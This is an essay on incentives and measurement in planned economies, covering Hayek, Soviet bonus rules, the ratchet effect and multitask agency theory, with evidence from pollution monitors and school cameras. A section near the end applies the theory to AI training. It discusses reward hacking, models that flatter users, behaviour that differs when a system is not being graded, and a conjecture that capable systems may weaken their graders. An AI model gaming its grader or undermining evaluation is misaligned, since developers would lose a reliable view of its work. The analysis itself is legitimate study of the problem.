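Hayek later made a different argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He grants that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if planners had all the relevant facts, but he argues that no single mind ever has them. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a ship is about to sail half empty. When a statistician adds up machines and ships, the total leaves out these useful details. Some of this knowledge, he says, cannot enter statistics at all.

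Hayek thought prices made it unnecessary to collect such facts. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. They need to know only the price and the situation in their own workshops.

Technology has weakened part of this argument. Statisticians in 1945 had to lump together items that differed in place and quality, but a modern database can record them separately, and a shipping company can track a half-empty ship by satellite. Cottrell and Cockshott wanted to collect production data through a national network of cheap personal computers, with a spreadsheet for each enterprise and a standard code for each product. Large companies already coordinate huge numbers of people by instruction. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon's point that most economic activity, in America as in the Soviet Union, happened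 inside organisations. But those companies can use market prices, which a planner for a whole country would lack.

Hayek would be wrong if a planner working from records alone could run a changing industry as well as the people in it. Computers have made that more plausible for routine matters like inventory and transport. It is harder to see how they could record a foreman's hunch about a new process before anyone has tried it.

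Hayek also writes that local knowledge is useful only if the people who have it make the decisions themselves or cooperate actively with whoever does. A foreman may know that a lathe runs better when warm but never have mentioned it because nobody asked. Better records could help in that case. A director may instead know that the factory can make 120 machines but lie when asked and report 102. That knowledge is easy to put into numbers, but the director has a reason to withhold it.

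### Does AI reopen the question?

Interest in planning has revived as computing has advanced. Boettke and colleagues describe a 2020 article in which the economist Duncan Foley finds it ironic that Mises declared the calculation impossible shortly before others laid the foundations for computers that could do it. The title of Cockshott (2019), *How Feasible are Jack Ma's Proposals for Computerized Planning?*, refers to the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had suggested that large amounts of data might make a planned economy workable.

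Boettke and colleagues reply that Foley misunderstands the problem. In their view, prices contain knowledge that emerges only when rival owners compete, for instance by betting their own money on which factory to build. Without that competition the knowledge would not exist, so an AI system could not collect it. This claim is stronger than Hayek's remark about idle machines, and a better database would not answer it. It is also hard to test, since any successful plan might depend on knowledge from markets elsewhere. Like Mises's original argument, it would apply even if every manager were honest.

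The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, considers what he calls "AI socialism", the hope that AI could compute a better allocation of resources than markets do. He agrees with Hayek that statistics can't capture some knowledge, but he worries more about power. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so no miscalculation caused the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, in which five million people died. This is a serious objection to giving a central authority a perfect planning machine, but it concerns the aims of the people at the top and doesn't address whether the people below would tell them the truth.

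An AI planner would face that question as soon as it began to learn, because it would presumably learn what factories can do from records of what they have done. If directors have held back output for years, those records are accurate but don't show the hidden capacity.

### Who would stop the managers cheating?

Hayek raised the question of honesty in a 1940 reply to Lange. As the economist Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in an introduction to Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the heads of enterprises and whether anyone could prevent them from cheating. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, inspectors would have to calculate the cost of every alternative, which would require an enormous bureaucracy.

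Lange's scheme is weak because only the manager knows the factory's costs. Suppose the board sets the price of a machine at 100 roubles, and a factory could make 120 machines a year before the cost of making one more reached that price. Its director claims the limit is 102 machines. Customers want more than that, so the board sees a shortage and raises the price. The director now makes fewer machines and gets more for each one. The board can see from the warehouses only that machines are scarce, and a computer using the same information would just reach the wrong price sooner.

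Shalizi also mentions this problem, but says only that there is "no good mathematical way of dealing with" people who lie to the planners. This is slightly overstated, because mathematics can help design rewards that give people a reason to report the true figure, even though it can't recover that figure from a false one.

Advocates of computerised planning say less about lying. In his 1990 paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott lists poor data among the obstacles to optimal planning but considers the size of the calculation more significant. Elsewhere he discusses one kind of cheating, in which Soviet factories with targets in roubles made too many expensive goods and too few cheap ones. He argues that if planners could order an exact quantity of every product, factories could no longer do this, and planners would not need shadow prices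 to guide them.

This is the debate's best argument for using computing power against gaming, and it is largely correct. A factory with an order for 5,000 children's coats in stated sizes can't fulfil it with men's overcoats. But it can still make bad coats, since each of Nove's 12 million products probably covers a range of quality. It can also report coats that don't exist, or say beforehand that it can make only 4,000.

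Cottrell and Cockshott's own proposal has a similar gap. Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and spend them in shops, and planners would compare each product's price with its labour content. If a coat containing 20 hours of labour sold for 22, they would order more coats. But if the factory reported 25 hours, the same price would be below the reported labour content, and the planners would order fewer. A factory that feared closure would avoid such a lie, but it would help a director who wanted an easy target.

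Some advocates of planning do address these motives. In the early 1990s the American economists Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel proposed participatory economics, which they believed could solve the information and incentive problems without markets or central planners. Councils of workers and of consumers propose what they will make and use. A board announces provisional prices, and the councils revise their proposals until they are compatible. Other councils can reject a workplace's proposal if the output would be worth less than the resources used. A workplace that understated its capacity would therefore appear to be wasting good machines, and might lose them.

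That is a real incentive, and Soviet directors had nothing like it. But it works by comparison, so it would be weak where a workplace is the only one of its kind or where a whole industry understates its capacity by the same amount. Albert and Hahnel also wanted pay to depend on effort as judged by co-workers, who would have good reason to rate one another generously. A cap on each workplace's average rating would stop everyone from getting top marks. If the cap depends on how much output the workplace reports for the resources it used, though, workers could again raise their pay by overstating that output.

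## What does incentive theory predict when more is measured?

In the 1970s economists began to model lying to the planner mathematically. In their models, a principal, such as a planning agency, wants something done, and an agent, such as a factory director, does it and knows things the principal doesn't. The agent does whatever the rules reward most, so the economist looks for rules that reward honest and useful behaviour most. A new measurement helps only if the principal can use it to make a better rule, and sometimes a good rule makes the measurement unnecessary.

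### A bonus for naming a high target

The Soviet government introduced a rule of this kind in 1971 and made it compulsory for every enterprise. It was meant to stop directors from pleading for low targets, and Weitzman analysed it in 1976. Planners gave each enterprise a provisional target and a provisional bonus fund. The director could then name a different target, and the planned bonus moved with it:

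planned bonus = provisional bonus + β × (named target − provisional target)

At the end of the year the planners compared actual output with the named target. They added α roubles for each unit above it and subtracted γ roubles for each unit below it. The rule works if α < β < γ.

Suppose a factory can make 120 machines, but its provisional target is 100 and the provisional bonus is 100,000 roubles. The director gains 500 roubles for each machine added to the target (β) and 300 for each machine made beyond it (α), and loses 800 for each machine short of it (γ).

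| Target the director names | Planned bonus (roubles) | Correction at the end of the year | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 105,000 | +3,000 | 108,000 |
| 120 | 110,000 | none | 110,000 |
| 130 | 115,000 | −8,000 | 107,000 |

A director who keeps ten machines secret until December gets 300 roubles for each of them instead of 500. A director who promises ten more machines than the factory can make gains 500 roubles for each extra machine promised, but then loses 800 for each one not delivered. Directors therefore earn the most by reporting the true figure, even though nobody has inspected the factory.

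Directors seldom know their future output exactly. A promised machine earns 500 roubles and an unpromised one earns 300, so adding one more machine to the target gains 200 roubles if the factory makes it and loses 300 if the factory falls short. The expected gain equals the expected loss when the chance of success is 60 percent, so the director names the target with that chance of being reached. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 110 to 130, that target is 118.

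Weitzman argued that the rates should match what the machines are worth to the economy. The penalty for a shortfall should be high for raw materials, for example, because one missing delivery can hold up many factories. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates. Their instructions required only that γ be at least 30 percent above β, and α at least 30 percent below β.

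The rule deals only with hidden capacity. Weitzman assumes that the factory's mix of products is fixed, so the director can't reach the target by switching to easier products. He also assumes that the planners know how much the factory finally produced. If they rely on the director's report, a director who names 130, makes 120 and reports 130 collects 115,000 roubles, which is more than he would get by being honest. The planners would therefore still need independent inspectors, but to count finished machines rather than to estimate capacity.

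### Why directors did not trust the promise

Planners were supposed to set the figures for every year at the start of a five-year plan and then keep them unchanged. If the provisional target stays at 100, the honest director earns 110,000 roubles every year. But if the planners turn this year's output into next year's provisional target, the director has to make 120 machines to earn the old bonus of 100,000. A director who had hidden the extra capacity could still earn that bonus by making 100 machines.

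In *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), Weitzman built this feedback into a model of an enterprise that plans many periods ahead. For example, an extra machine earns the director 500 roubles this year but raises next year's provisional target by one, which cuts that year's bonus by 500 roubles. If planners raise the target by only half of the excess, the director loses 250 roubles the next year, 125 the year after that and so on, and the total still approaches 500. A delay weakens the effect, since several years of higher bonuses may outweigh a harder target later. Weitzman thought the five-year gap made the ratchet effect much less severe but did not remove it.

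That assumes the planners keep their word for five years. In 1983 Freixas and colleagues studied a planner who can't make a binding promise. The planner deals with a factory for two years and doesn't know whether it is good or weak. The following figures are this report's own calculations, using the simplest cost formula from their paper, in which costs rise with the square of output.

A machine is worth 1,000 roubles to the planner, who pays the factory that much for each one and deducts a fixed charge. At this rate a good factory would make 120 machines and a weak one 100. The planner sets the charge so that a weak factory just breaks even. A good factory then makes a surplus of 10,000 roubles if it produces 120 machines, or about 8,300 if it produces 100. If it produces 120 in the first year, the planner raises the charge in the second year until the surplus is gone. If it produces 100,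 the planner concludes that it is weak and leaves the charge alone, so the factory can make 10,000 roubles in the second year by producing 120. Over the two years, a good factory earns about 18,300 roubles if it hides its capacity in the first year and 10,000 if it doesn't.

The planner could get the truth by paying more at the start, but in this example the first-year rate would have to be almost two and a half times what a machine is worth. The required rate rises as the factories become more alike, because a good factory gives up little by imitating one that is nearly as good. Freixas and colleagues also find cases in which the planner does best by setting terms so harsh that weak factories stop producing, since a good factory can then pass for a weak one only by producing nothing.

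A planner would always do at least as well by making a binding promise, but Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners didn't. Nobody could force a planner to keep the promise, a successor might not feel bound by it, and a detailed long-term promise to thousands of enterprises would be very expensive to draw up. A planner might also learn something new about a factory while the promise was in force, and a binding promise would have to state in advance how the planner would respond to every such discovery. Richer measurement makes this harder because it produces more discoveries.

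Soviet directors had particular reason for distrust. Ministries could change output targets in the middle of a year. Weitzman notes that the new system's instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations, and that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses among enterprises. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that the system failed in practice because of the ratchet effect. This is plausible, but distrust may not have been the only cause, since Weitzman also mentions reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure.

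Managers can also game rules that rarely change. Domar (1972), in *On the Optimal Compensation of a Socialist Manager*, proposed a bonus based on a weighted mix of profit and sales. The planner would adjust the weights while learning about demand. He warned that a manager who worked out how the planner adjusted the weights might sacrifice some of this year's bonus to get better weights next year. But if the planner seldom changed them, groups of managers might profit from fictitious sales to one another.

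The ratchet effect depends a good deal on whether the agent can work for someone else. In experiments by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*), participants held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated the effect. A Soviet director could not offer the factory's services to a rival ministry, so the experiments without competition are the closer parallel. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020, *The Ratchet Effect*) surveyed senior managers and rejected the ratchet hypothesis. Managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, especially where long-term commitments were credible. Companies therefore seem able to avoid the ratchet effect when managers believe their promises, which fits the theory.

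### Truthfulness as a constraint

The American economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatible" for a rule that each participant does best by following honestly, given what only that participant knows. These bonus schemes were meant to meet that condition. The 1971 bonus does so for a single year, but not over several years if directors expect the planners to raise the target.

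Kantorovich's planner looks for the best plan that the available machines and materials allow. Hurwicz's idea adds a requirement for a planner who depends on directors' reports, which is that the plan must give no director a reason to lie. The best plan that meets this requirement is usually worse. In the example with two kinds of factory, the good one keeps a surplus of 10,000 roubles even in a single year, because the planner can't tell the two apart and has to set a charge that a weak factory can afford. Freixas and colleagues show that the planner should reduce this surplus by paying less per machine than a machine is worth, and accept some lost output in return. A faster computer can find the best compromise between surplus and output, but it can't remove the need for one. An independent test of capacity could, because the planner would no longer have to pay the director for the information.

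Economists who had designed step-by-step procedures for central planning mostly left this out. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, review about a dozen of these procedures, in which planners and enterprises exchange trial prices or quantities until they reach a good plan. They conclude that the procedures solve the problem of gathering technical information in theory, but "simply assume truthful reporting". They suggest that planners could check reports by investigating or by comparing similar enterprises. They note that shareholders have much the same trouble with company managers, and leave open whether central planners are worse off.

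### When is another measurement worth having?

The clearest argument for richer measurement comes from Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In its model, the principal sees the result of the agent's work but not the effort, and the result also depends on luck. A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work hard. Payment by results does, but it also lowers the agent's pay when luck is bad, and an agent who dislikes risk will want higher pay in return. Holmstrom proves that any further information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the principal uses it well.

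Suppose steel arrives late one year in five. A hard-working director misses the target only in those years, while a lazy one misses it every year. If the ministry punishes every miss, it punishes the hard-working director one year in five for the railway's delay. If the ministry also has the delivery records, it can punish only the misses that happen when steel was on time. The hard-working director is then never punished, so the ministry no longer has to pay directors extra for bearing that risk.

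Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025) gives Holmstrom's condition that a second measure is worthless exactly when the first is a "sufficient statistic" for both. Once the principal knows the first measure, the second then provides no more information about effort. A careless copy of the output report is an example, because its errors are unrelated to how hard anyone worked. Collecting the same figure from the same office ten times a year, as Soviet ministries often did, may add almost nothing.

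Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb report that economists regard this principle as perhaps the most robust result in the field. But Holmstrom's proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that isn't always valid, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* gives examples where an informative signal has no value. These examples depend on exact numerical coincidences, so even a slight change in the numbers restores the result.

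A more serious limitation is that Holmstrom's agent decides only how hard to work, whereas a real director also decides what to work on.

### Paying for one task at the expense of another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends the model to an agent with several tasks. It starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model both can be right, because a bonus affects how hard the agent works and how the agent divides that effort among tasks.

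Their example of a builder renovating a house gives the most extreme result. The owner can measure whether the job is on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. The builder is content to work a normal day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided between care and speed, so the owner can ask for some of each. But if the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder does better by putting every hour into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner has a good measure of whether the job is on time.

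This result depends on the builder being indifferent between the tasks. In a more general case with one measured task and one unmeasured task, the bonus shrinks but need not disappear. In words, their formula is

best bonus rate = (value of extra effort on the measured task − value of the effort it draws away from the other task) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)

If learning grammar takes time away from creative writing, the best bonus for grammar is smaller, and possibly negative. If teaching grammar makes writing easier to teach, the bonus should be larger than it would be for grammar alone.

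Soviet bonus rules look particularly bad by this formula. A director lost the whole bonus for narrowly missing the output plan but usually lost nothing for neglecting quality. The centre usually responded by adding another indicator. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that it should also have considered a much smaller bonus for output, at least where it could not measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steadier wage.

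They support the theory with evidence on how companies pay people. In the American electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue before costs, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the same chain typically had no explicit bonus. According to the theory, a strong incentive to sell is less dangerous for franchisees because they own the business and lose money if they let it run down. These patterns fit the theory but don't test it very strictly, because firms may choose such contracts for other reasons.

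The model also partly covers false accounting. If an agent can raise the measured result by wasting resources on manipulating it, the principal should again weaken the bonus.

This is all consistent with Holmstrom's earlier result. The harm comes from attaching too large a reward to a new measurement, not from having the measurement, which the principal can always ignore.

### Applying the theory to AI graders

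Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. The developer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the grader's score takes the place of pay. They assume that good work has several dimensions, that the grader measures only some of them, and that the system responds to the grader and has limited effort to divide. Extra effort on any one task brings diminishing returns.

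They also assume that the system behaves as if it cared partly about the score and partly about what the developer really wants. The share that depends on the score is λ. If *w* is what a task is worth to the developer and *r* is the weight the grader gives it, the system acts as if the task were worth

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the grader measures it

(1 − λ)*w* if the grader doesn't

The grader adds an incentive for each measured task but not for the others. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured task and usually puts in less, so the developer gets less than the best possible total. They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium, meaning that fixing individual tricks will not end it.

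These two cases are this report's own and use their model. A system has 90 units of effort for tasks A, B and C. A task's value is its worth to the developer times the square root of the effort spent on it. λ is one half, and the grader gives each measured task a weight of 1.

In the first case, all three tasks are worth 1. If the grader measures only A, the system acts as if A were worth 1 and the other two ½ each. With square-root returns, it divides effort in proportion to the squares of these values, 4 to 1 to 1, which gives 60, 15 and 15 units. The total value is √60 + √15 + √15, or about 15.5. In the second case, C is worth 2 instead of 1.

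| | Effort on A, B and C | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal worth:** grader measures A | 60, 15, 15 | 15.5 |
| Grader measures A and B | 40, 40, 10 | 15.8 |
| Best possible | 30, 30, 30 | 16.4 |
| **C worth double:** grader measures A | 40, 10, 40 | 22.1 |
| Grader measures A and B | 30, 30, 30 | 21.9 |
| Best possible | 15, 15, 60 | 23.2 |

When the tasks are worth the same, measuring B improves the total but cuts effort on C from 15 units to 10. Neglect becomes more concentrated on C, which nobody checks. If C is worth double, measuring B makes the developer worse off, because it moves ten units of effort from the most valuable task to a less valuable one.

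Wang and Huang say that when a system can't weaken its grader, the developer can improve outcomes by measuring more. The second case is an exception because the grader gives B too much weight. If B had a weight of one third instead of 1, measuring it would raise the total slightly, from 22.1 to 22.2. But to choose that weight, the developer would have to know how much C was worth, and C is the task the grader can't measure.

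Oddly, the model also predicts that a system will divide its effort perfectly if the grader measures nothing, because the system then values each task at half its true worth, which keeps the proportions correct. Developers use graders because a system needs training before it can do the tasks well. The model leaves this out, so it is best understood as a theory of how an already capable system divides its effort.

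Wang and Huang hope to predict reward hacking before a system is released. They define a distortion index for each task, which is the value the system acts on divided by the true value. Developers can often calculate how strongly an automated grader responds to a given quality, such as length or politeness, and comparing this with what users want seems a useful check. If human raters prefer a pleasant wrong answer to an uncomfortable correct one, the index for pleasing the user will exceed the index for accuracy, and the system will flatter users.

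What a task's index implies depends on how it compares with the others, so they are wrong to treat a value below 1 as a sign that the system will neglect a measured task. If the grader in the first case measures only A and gives it a weight of 0.8, the index for A is 0.9, yet the system puts about 56 units of effort into A, nearly twice the ideal 30.

### Is gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang's strongest claim is that any grader with a finite number of measurements will produce gaming. They accept that their theorem does not apply if the grader measures everything of value. They consider this possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof, but unrealistic for AI in general. Even a grader that measures everything needs the right weights to get the best result. In the second case, if the grader also measures C and gives all three tasks a weight of 1, the total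 is 23.0. The total reaches the best possible 23.2 only if C gets a weight of 2.

A long list of measures isn't always necessary either. If a single score adds up all three tasks in proportion to their true worth, the system divides its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. The example shows that their theorem depends on some valued quality having no effect on the score, which is a stronger assumption than the score being finite. In practice hardly anyone could weight every quality exactly right, so some gaming is very likely. How much depends on the particular grader and can't be worked out from the theorem.

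Random checks can also replace complete ones. In the first case, suppose the grader measures only one task each time, picked by an even lottery after the work is finished. A system that maximises its expected score then spends 30 units on each task, which is the best possible result. If C is worth double, the lottery should pick it twice as often as A or B. This works only if the grader can measure any task the lottery picks. If nobody can measure C, an even lottery between A and B in the first case still leaves C with only about 16 units instead of the ideal 30.

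Keeping the list of graded measures secret is less dependable than choosing the measures at random. A fixed secret list may work for a while, but a director will learn what is on it from a few years of bonuses. An AI system doesn't have to work out the list, because training strengthens whatever behavior has raised its score.

If the agent fully shares the principal's goal, λ is zero and the problem disappears. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that an agent with the same objective needs no bonus. Partial agreement also helps a lot. In the first case, reducing λ from one half to one tenth raises the total to 16.41 when the grader measures only A, close to the best possible total of 16.43. Measuring B as well then adds about 0.001, compared with 0.3 when λ is one half. In this example, better measurement and better motives each make the other less necessary, whereas Wang and Huang describe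 them as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. But λ is hard to observe. Wang and Huang would estimate it by comparing what a system does under evaluation with what it does otherwise, which requires watching the system when it doesn't think anyone is grading it.

Correlation between tasks can also reduce gaming. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and clearer, rewarding accuracy will also improve clarity somewhat. Wang and Huang agree that correlation reduces gaming, but they expect some neglect of unrewarded tasks to remain wherever the correlation is imperfect.

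Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, such as search engines and databases, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950. If each tool and each pair needs its own check, ten tools need 55 checks and a hundred need 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91 percent of the checks needed for ten tools, but only 10 percent for a hundred. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every interaction equal weight. They also assume that the harm always grows as coverage falls, and the case where C is worth double contradicts this. A developer who checks the few interactions that matter most could have low coverage and little gaming.

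In the results so far, the grader stays intact. Wang and Huang also offer a conjecture, separate from their theorems, about systems capable enough to weaken it. Below some level of capability, a system would put all its effort into the tasks. Above that level, extra effort on the tasks would bring so little that the system would gain more by making its work hard to assess. A more capable system could then be worth less to its developer, and adding measurements might not help, because the system could weaken the grader faster than the developer could add checks. The officials in Ovruch did something similar when they made the buyer's and seller's potato records agree. But Wang and Huang have not proved that such a threshold exists in general. They would still have to show that the advantage of weakening the grader, once it appears, keeps growing with capability, which depends on how easily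 a given grader can be confused.

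## What happened elsewhere when sensors and cameras replaced self-reports?

Since 2000, several governments and charities have replaced self-reports with sensors, sealed cameras and time clocks. Economists have checked the results against satellite readings and surprise visits, so these cases provide much better evidence on independent measurement than the few Soviet attempts do.

### A direct line from the station to the ministry

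Local officials in China had good reason to understate air pollution, because the central government had made cleaner air an important target and promoted officials partly on results. Until about 2012, the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central authorities, who did not check them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings in 2008, and they were typically higher than the official ones, which gave the public some grounds for suspicion.

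The government then connected the stations to a network that sends readings to the centre in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) studied how this change affected reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide) at 654 stations in 123 cities. The air was unlikely to get worse on the day a city joined the network, so a sudden jump in the reports would suggest that the city had been understating its pollution. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 percent of the average reading after the change. Satellite measurements of haze and monitors at US consulates showed no such jump.

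The stations kept measuring PM10 with the same instruments, but local staff could no longer edit the figures before they reached the ministry, and the network raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations conflicted. Most of the terminals planned for OGAS would still have let local staff edit the figures.

The pattern of cheating also fits the incentives. The central government judged cities by an air pollution index, and PM10 determined the index more than 90 percent of the time. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Poorer and dirtier cities had understated PM10 the most, while a measure of corruption convictions among local officials predicted very little of the understatement.

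The jump varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate it separately in 74 of them. It was statistically significant in 33, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. The average for the 74 cities falls from 29 micrograms to 17 when more precise estimates get more weight, so the headline figure may considerably overstate how much a typical city cheated.

The deadlines for joining the network fell on 1 January, when Chinese air is at its worst, so the season could also have raised the readings. The economists adjusted for season and weather, and compared stations with their nearest neighbours in cities that had not yet joined. They found that reported PM10 stayed roughly 24 to 32 percent higher over the following year.

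### When officials can reach the sensor

Once local officials could no longer change the numbers, some interfered with the sensors. In Xi'an, in north-western China, staff blocked air samplers with cotton to lower the readings. According to Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors*, the data itself made the national oversight body suspicious. Radio Free Asia's *China Holds Five Officials Over 'Falsification' of Air Monitoring Data* adds that investigators accused staff of removing surveillance camera recordings. China Daily reports that in June 2017 a court sentenced seven people, including the heads of two district environmental bureaus, to more than a year in prison.

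The prison sentences did not end such attempts. In January 2018, *Officials blasted for literally watering down bad air data* (Li, 2018) reported that officials in Jiangxi and Henan provinces had water sprayed near monitoring stations. The environment ministry, which ran more than 1,300 stations, admitted that it lacked effective punishments for interference.

Nobody knows how many similar tricks went undetected. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), by Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann, reports statistically significant differences between readings from local stations and those from monitors at US embassies and consulates. Differences in location could explain some of this. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that selective and false reporting had been the usual methods of manipulation, and the network made both much harder. An official who uses cotton to tamper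 with a monitor has to visit the station and risks being caught on camera. If only one station suddenly shows clean air, readings from nearby stations will expose the tampering.

Chinese power plants had more control over their instruments. From 2007 the government required certain large polluters to install monitors that automatically recorded the gases in their chimneys, but the plants operated these monitors themselves. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas to 200, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses the monitors' data for 256 coal plants in four provinces. For 35 plants with little other power generation nearby, it compares this data with NASA satellite readings of the surrounding air.

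| | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a limit of 200 | −28 percent | −19 percent |
| Regions with a limit of 50 | −40 percent | none |

These are ordinary percentages. The paper reports changes in logarithms, which make the falls look larger (51 percent instead of 40, for example).

Plants cut their emissions where the new limit was fairly easy to meet, but where it was hard to meet, their monitors recorded a large improvement that the satellite did not detect. Karplus and colleagues think falsification is plausible, but they also suggest that plants may have shifted work to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. Another reason for suspicion is that monitors in the strict regions stopped supplying data for an average of 19 days, after which the plants reported much better compliance. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been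 lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that couldn't afford new equipment had a reason to falsify its data instead.

The comparison is far better documented than the story of satellite photographs exposing the Uzbek cotton fraud, but its sample is small. The strict regions supplied 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which suggests only about seven plants. The satellite estimate for those regions has a margin of error of roughly 20 percent in either direction, so they may have made a modest real improvement. Many plants were also honest about failing. Plants' own monitors in the strict regions recorded emissions above the new limit in about half of all hours just after the deadline.

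### Cleaner air every sixth day

In the United States, many air pollution stations measure particles on only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar before the year begins. Counties that exceed the legal limits face expensive restrictions on industry. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

The study covers 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around stations that measured every day. When a station closed, the gap there disappeared, although the EPA kept publishing the monitoring calendar. The gap was largest when a county was in danger of breaking the rules, and it exceeded 7 percent after a month in which fine-particle pollution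 had been above the annual limit.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap between monitored and unmonitored days. They issue warnings when pollution is high, asking residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The extra warnings can't explain the whole gap, since they made up only about 100 of the 6,232 Zou examined. Factories probably contributed too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, who often run below full capacity and so can choose when to produce.

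Nobody in this account needed to falsify anything, because the stations accurately measured air that really was cleaner that day. People just did less to keep the air clean on days that weren't measured. The theory of random checks suggests making the schedule unpredictable, but the EPA had chosen a fixed calendar partly because a random one would have been costly to administer. Measuring more often also works. At stations that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per station, against $21,000 for every sixth day. Across about 600 stations, measuring every sixth day saved roughly $12 million a year.

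Even a daily schedule only helps if the monitor is running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to shut down when local governments forecast bad air. They found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected a third less data on days with pollution alerts. An inspector would struggle to spot this from one missing reading, because monitors also break down for ordinary reasons.

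### The same charity, two results

Two experiments in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, in north-western India, show that the effect of monitoring depends heavily on who uses the data. The charity Seva Mandir ran both, the first in its own village schools and the second in government clinics.

In September 2003 Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools and compared them with 56 others. Each school had only one teacher, so it closed whenever the teacher stayed away. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. The camera printed the date and time on each picture, and heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons for changing them. A day counted as attendance if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. A teacher with a camera earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' attendance and 50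 rupees for each further day. A teacher who attended for 20 days therefore earned 1,000 rupees, the same as the fixed monthly salary in the other schools.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports that teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for teachers without them. The researchers measured attendance with their own surprise visits. After a year, pupils whose teachers had cameras scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, which would move an average pupil up about seven places in a group of 100.

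Attendance under the pay formula suggests that the teachers were responding to the money rather than the monitoring. A teacher who had attended only five days by late in the month could not get past ten, so further days brought no extra pay. Teachers in that position came to school noticeably more often once a new month began, while those who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the financial incentive alone could explain the difference between the two groups of schools.

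There was little cheating. The researchers could compare photographs with a surprise visit on 1,337 occasions, and the two agreed 80 percent of the time. In 4 percent of cases the teacher had left between two valid photographs. The rules worked against teachers more often. In 13 percent of cases the visitor found the school open, but the photographs did not qualify for payment. Four years after the programme began, attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72 percent against 61, although the gap had roughly halved.

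Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses, as Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) describe in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*. Nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day, using locked, password-protected machines. The charity collected the registers and reported absences to the local health administration, which was supposed to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of these days. Nurses who missed more than half for a second month would face suspension.

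The monitoring program worked very well for six months at clinics with a single nurse. During that time, surprise visitors found 59 percent of the monitored nurses at work on the monitored day, compared with 30 percent at the other clinics. Over the next eight months, attendance was 43 percent in both groups, and by the end the monitored nurses were absent slightly more often than the others.

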